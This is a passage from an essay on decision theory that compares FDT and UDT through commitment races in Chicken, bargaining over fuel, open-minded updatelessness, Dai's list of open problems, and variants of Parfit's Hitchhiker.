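If you wait to see what the other driver does and respond sensibly, she will dare because she knows you will swerve, and you lose 1. If you throw your steering wheel out of the window while she can still respond, she swerves and you lose nothing. But she may have already thrown hers out too, in which case you crash and lose 10. If the probability of that is *q*, committing is worth −10*q* on average and waiting is worth −1, so committing is better when *q* is below 10%.

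Suppose both drivers put *q* at 5%. Each expects to lose 0.5 by committing and 1 by waiting, so both commit and each loses 10. Each had reason to hurry, because learning that the other had committed would have forced her to swerve.

FDT would prevent this crash if the drivers knew they ran the same procedure. Each would compare the −10 from both committing with the −0.5 from both swerving, and both would swerve. But most opponents are only partly alike, and FDT has no settled account of partial dependence. Soto notes that an FDT agent can get caught in a race to commit, like any other agent, if its prior favours committing without further thought.

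Kokotajlo explains that who moves "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on who chooses earlier. The person in the demand game could write her 9 an hour after the agent wrote its 1 and still have moved first in this sense, because the agent based its number on a simulation of her. Agents who never meet can therefore also race to move first, provided each can reason about what the other is like.

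Agents who commit only to resisting bullying can still end up fighting if they disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two such agents whose standards of fairness come from different theories of bargaining. Suppose they must divide 100 litres of fuel, and the first can use it all while the second has a tank that holds only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50 litres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first gets about 66.7 litres and the second about 33.3. If the first vows to fight rather than accept less than its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, and the second vows the same for its Nash share, they will fight, because their demands add up to about 116.7 litres.

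Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they are wise enough to see this coming, because the advantage of being first pushes them to stop thinking early. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, while a program might do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way of making the commitment binding.

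### Commitment against learning

Updateless agents act as they would have committed themselves to act, but Soto argues that this doesn't settle such conflicts because it involves a trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns can avoid a crash when its opponent has already committed, but opponents who know this can exploit it. If its acts don't depend on what it learns, it can't be exploited this way, but it has to rely on whatever it believed when it chose its policy.

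The trade-off applies to any piece of information. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help you win a quiz but make you lose the benefit of Omega's offer. If you could foresee that you would need the digit only for the quiz, you could plan to work it out then and forget it afterwards. But you usually can't foresee which facts will help you, or when.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant. He sees learning as responding to new information the way your past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent can look at anything without ending up worse off. Soto agrees that such an agent may look, but replies that it must use its prior to decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which facts, and it can decide wrongly. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may then fail to coordinate.

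This answer seems fair. Yudkowsky's point shows that the agent does as well as possible judged by its own prior, but the same was true of a driver who put *q* at 5% and crashed.

An agent might try to avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use. Soto replies that this choice would depend on everything the agent had learned, and an opponent could exploit that dependence too. If the choice didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be back to relying on its prior. Soto allows that practical remedies may work well among the agents that actually exist, since they may find most kinds of thinking safe. Another commenter is more pessimistic about theory and thinks multiplayer games will never reduce to single-player ones, so decision theorists should stop hoping for a rule that covers both.

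Most of these problems don't arise in Parfit's Hitchhiker, because the traveller and the driver want compatible things. In Chicken, if an opponent can easily foresee that an agent will swerve, the opponent has a reason to drive straight. The traveller, by contrast, wants the driver to foresee that he will pay, because she will then rescue him.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also omit a possibility entirely. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly. As in the example above, she loses 1 if she swerves when dared and 10 if they crash. Alice plans to dare whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever her policy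 is.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new thought and keeps to her plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of crazy predictors, and switches to the policy that was best under that prior. If she thinks she should have given them a probability of one half, daring had an expected value of −5 and giving way −1, so she gives way. With these payoffs, she gives way whenever that probability is above 10%.

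Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. A sane predictor can foresee that seeing him dare would make Alice think of crazy predictors, so he dares on purpose. She loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against him. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both follow the best policy by the revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation in every case. They prefer to follow the revised prior and accept the risk. They leave open how an agent should set that prior, which is a large gap because Alice's answer depends on it.

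The traveller's decision is much less sensitive to such surprises. Suppose it occurs to him in town that some drivers rescue everybody, and let *u* be the prior probability he should have given to meeting one. Under that prior, a policy of paying gains him an expected $979,010 × (1 − *u*) with ordinary drivers and costs him an expected $1,000 × *u* with generous ones. He should still pay unless *u* is above about 99.9%.

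Demski defends a related view in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, citing the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the prior, each week's payment is as good a bet as the last, so a follower of UDT pays forever. After a hundred weeks she has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed, and Demski expects many readers who paid happily the first time to feel foolish by then. He thinks they would feel even more foolish if Omega kept using the same digit of pi instead of a coin toss.

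Demski's deeper worry is that UDT may prevent an agent from learning what problem it faces. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent has to start with a broad prior that gives real weight to many strange possibilities. If some of those strange worlds would reward it for how it behaves in this one, UDT may have it keep acting to earn those rewards indefinitely, whatever it observes. He suggests that an agent should eventually act as though it had updated on each fact, though perhaps slowly. It could then pay Omega for a while and later stop.

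An agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski answers that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that UDT agents would keep UDT either, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior might well give it up by mistake. The argument that UDT is stable assumes that the agent keeps trusting its prior, but Demski thinks real agents are still working out which prior they should trust.

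His suggestion could matter in Parfit's Hitchhiker if payment is due long after the rescue. A traveller who has to pay at the first cash machine may still ignore the fact that he is in town when he decides whether to pay. If payment is due in thirty years, he may treat his rescue as settled by then, and a driver who foresees this will leave him behind.

### Dai's list and later replies

Dai became less confident in UDT over time. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggests that MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest in a set of new puzzles. He lists seven problems he knew of no definitive solution to:

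- People seem to care about themselves in particular, but UDT ranks whole histories of the world and has no place for such values.
- Commitment races can take place in thought as well as in time, and nobody knows how to make logical updatelessness work.
- UDT treats different views about how to reason from one's own existence as different preferences, and it is unclear where those preferences come from.
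- A few followers of CDT can do better than the UDT agents around them.
- Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.
- Nobody has settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether the definitions would lead to sensible choices.

The problem about a few followers of CDT is easy to work through. Suppose people pair up at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Most follow UDT, a fraction *f* follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. If the UDT agents cooperate, the averages are

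$$\text{UDT: } 2(1-f) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } 3(1-f) + f = 3 - 2f$$

The CDT agents are always ahead by 1. If the UDT agents defected too, they would get only 1 each, so they would gain nothing by defecting as long as *f* is below one half. If people tended to copy whoever did best, CDT would spread and everyone's average would fall towards 1. The CDT agents do better only because their partners can't tell which kind of agent they are facing. A traveller who would refuse to pay has no such advantage, because the driver can tell a payer from a refuser.

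Later work hasn't removed commitment races from the list. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its method could keep a slight conflict between two sides' commitments from becoming a disaster. Under another proposal, commitments would become binding only after a delay, during which each side could see the other's and withdraw its own, but this could start new races over what to do when the delay ends.

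### A driver who can name her price

Commitment races don't arise in the standard desert case because the fare is fixed at $1,000, so the traveller and the driver have nothing to bargain about. The traveller would have a harder problem if the driver could look at his face and then choose the fare.

A follower of FDT will pay a driver who is 99% accurate any fare up to about $989,900. If the trip costs the driver $100, any fare between those amounts leaves both of them better off than no rescue. A driver who understands FDT could therefore ask for $989,000, and the follower would pay it, much as the agent in the demand game settles for $1.

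The hitchhiker would do better to be someone who refuses to pay more than $1,000, provided the driver sees this and lowers her price, but she would do better to be someone who never lowers it. FDT favours refusing if her price depends on the output of his decision procedure, and paying if she set it without regard to him. He may not know which is true, and he has little time to find out. If she has already committed to asking $900,000, a policy of refusing leaves him in the desert.
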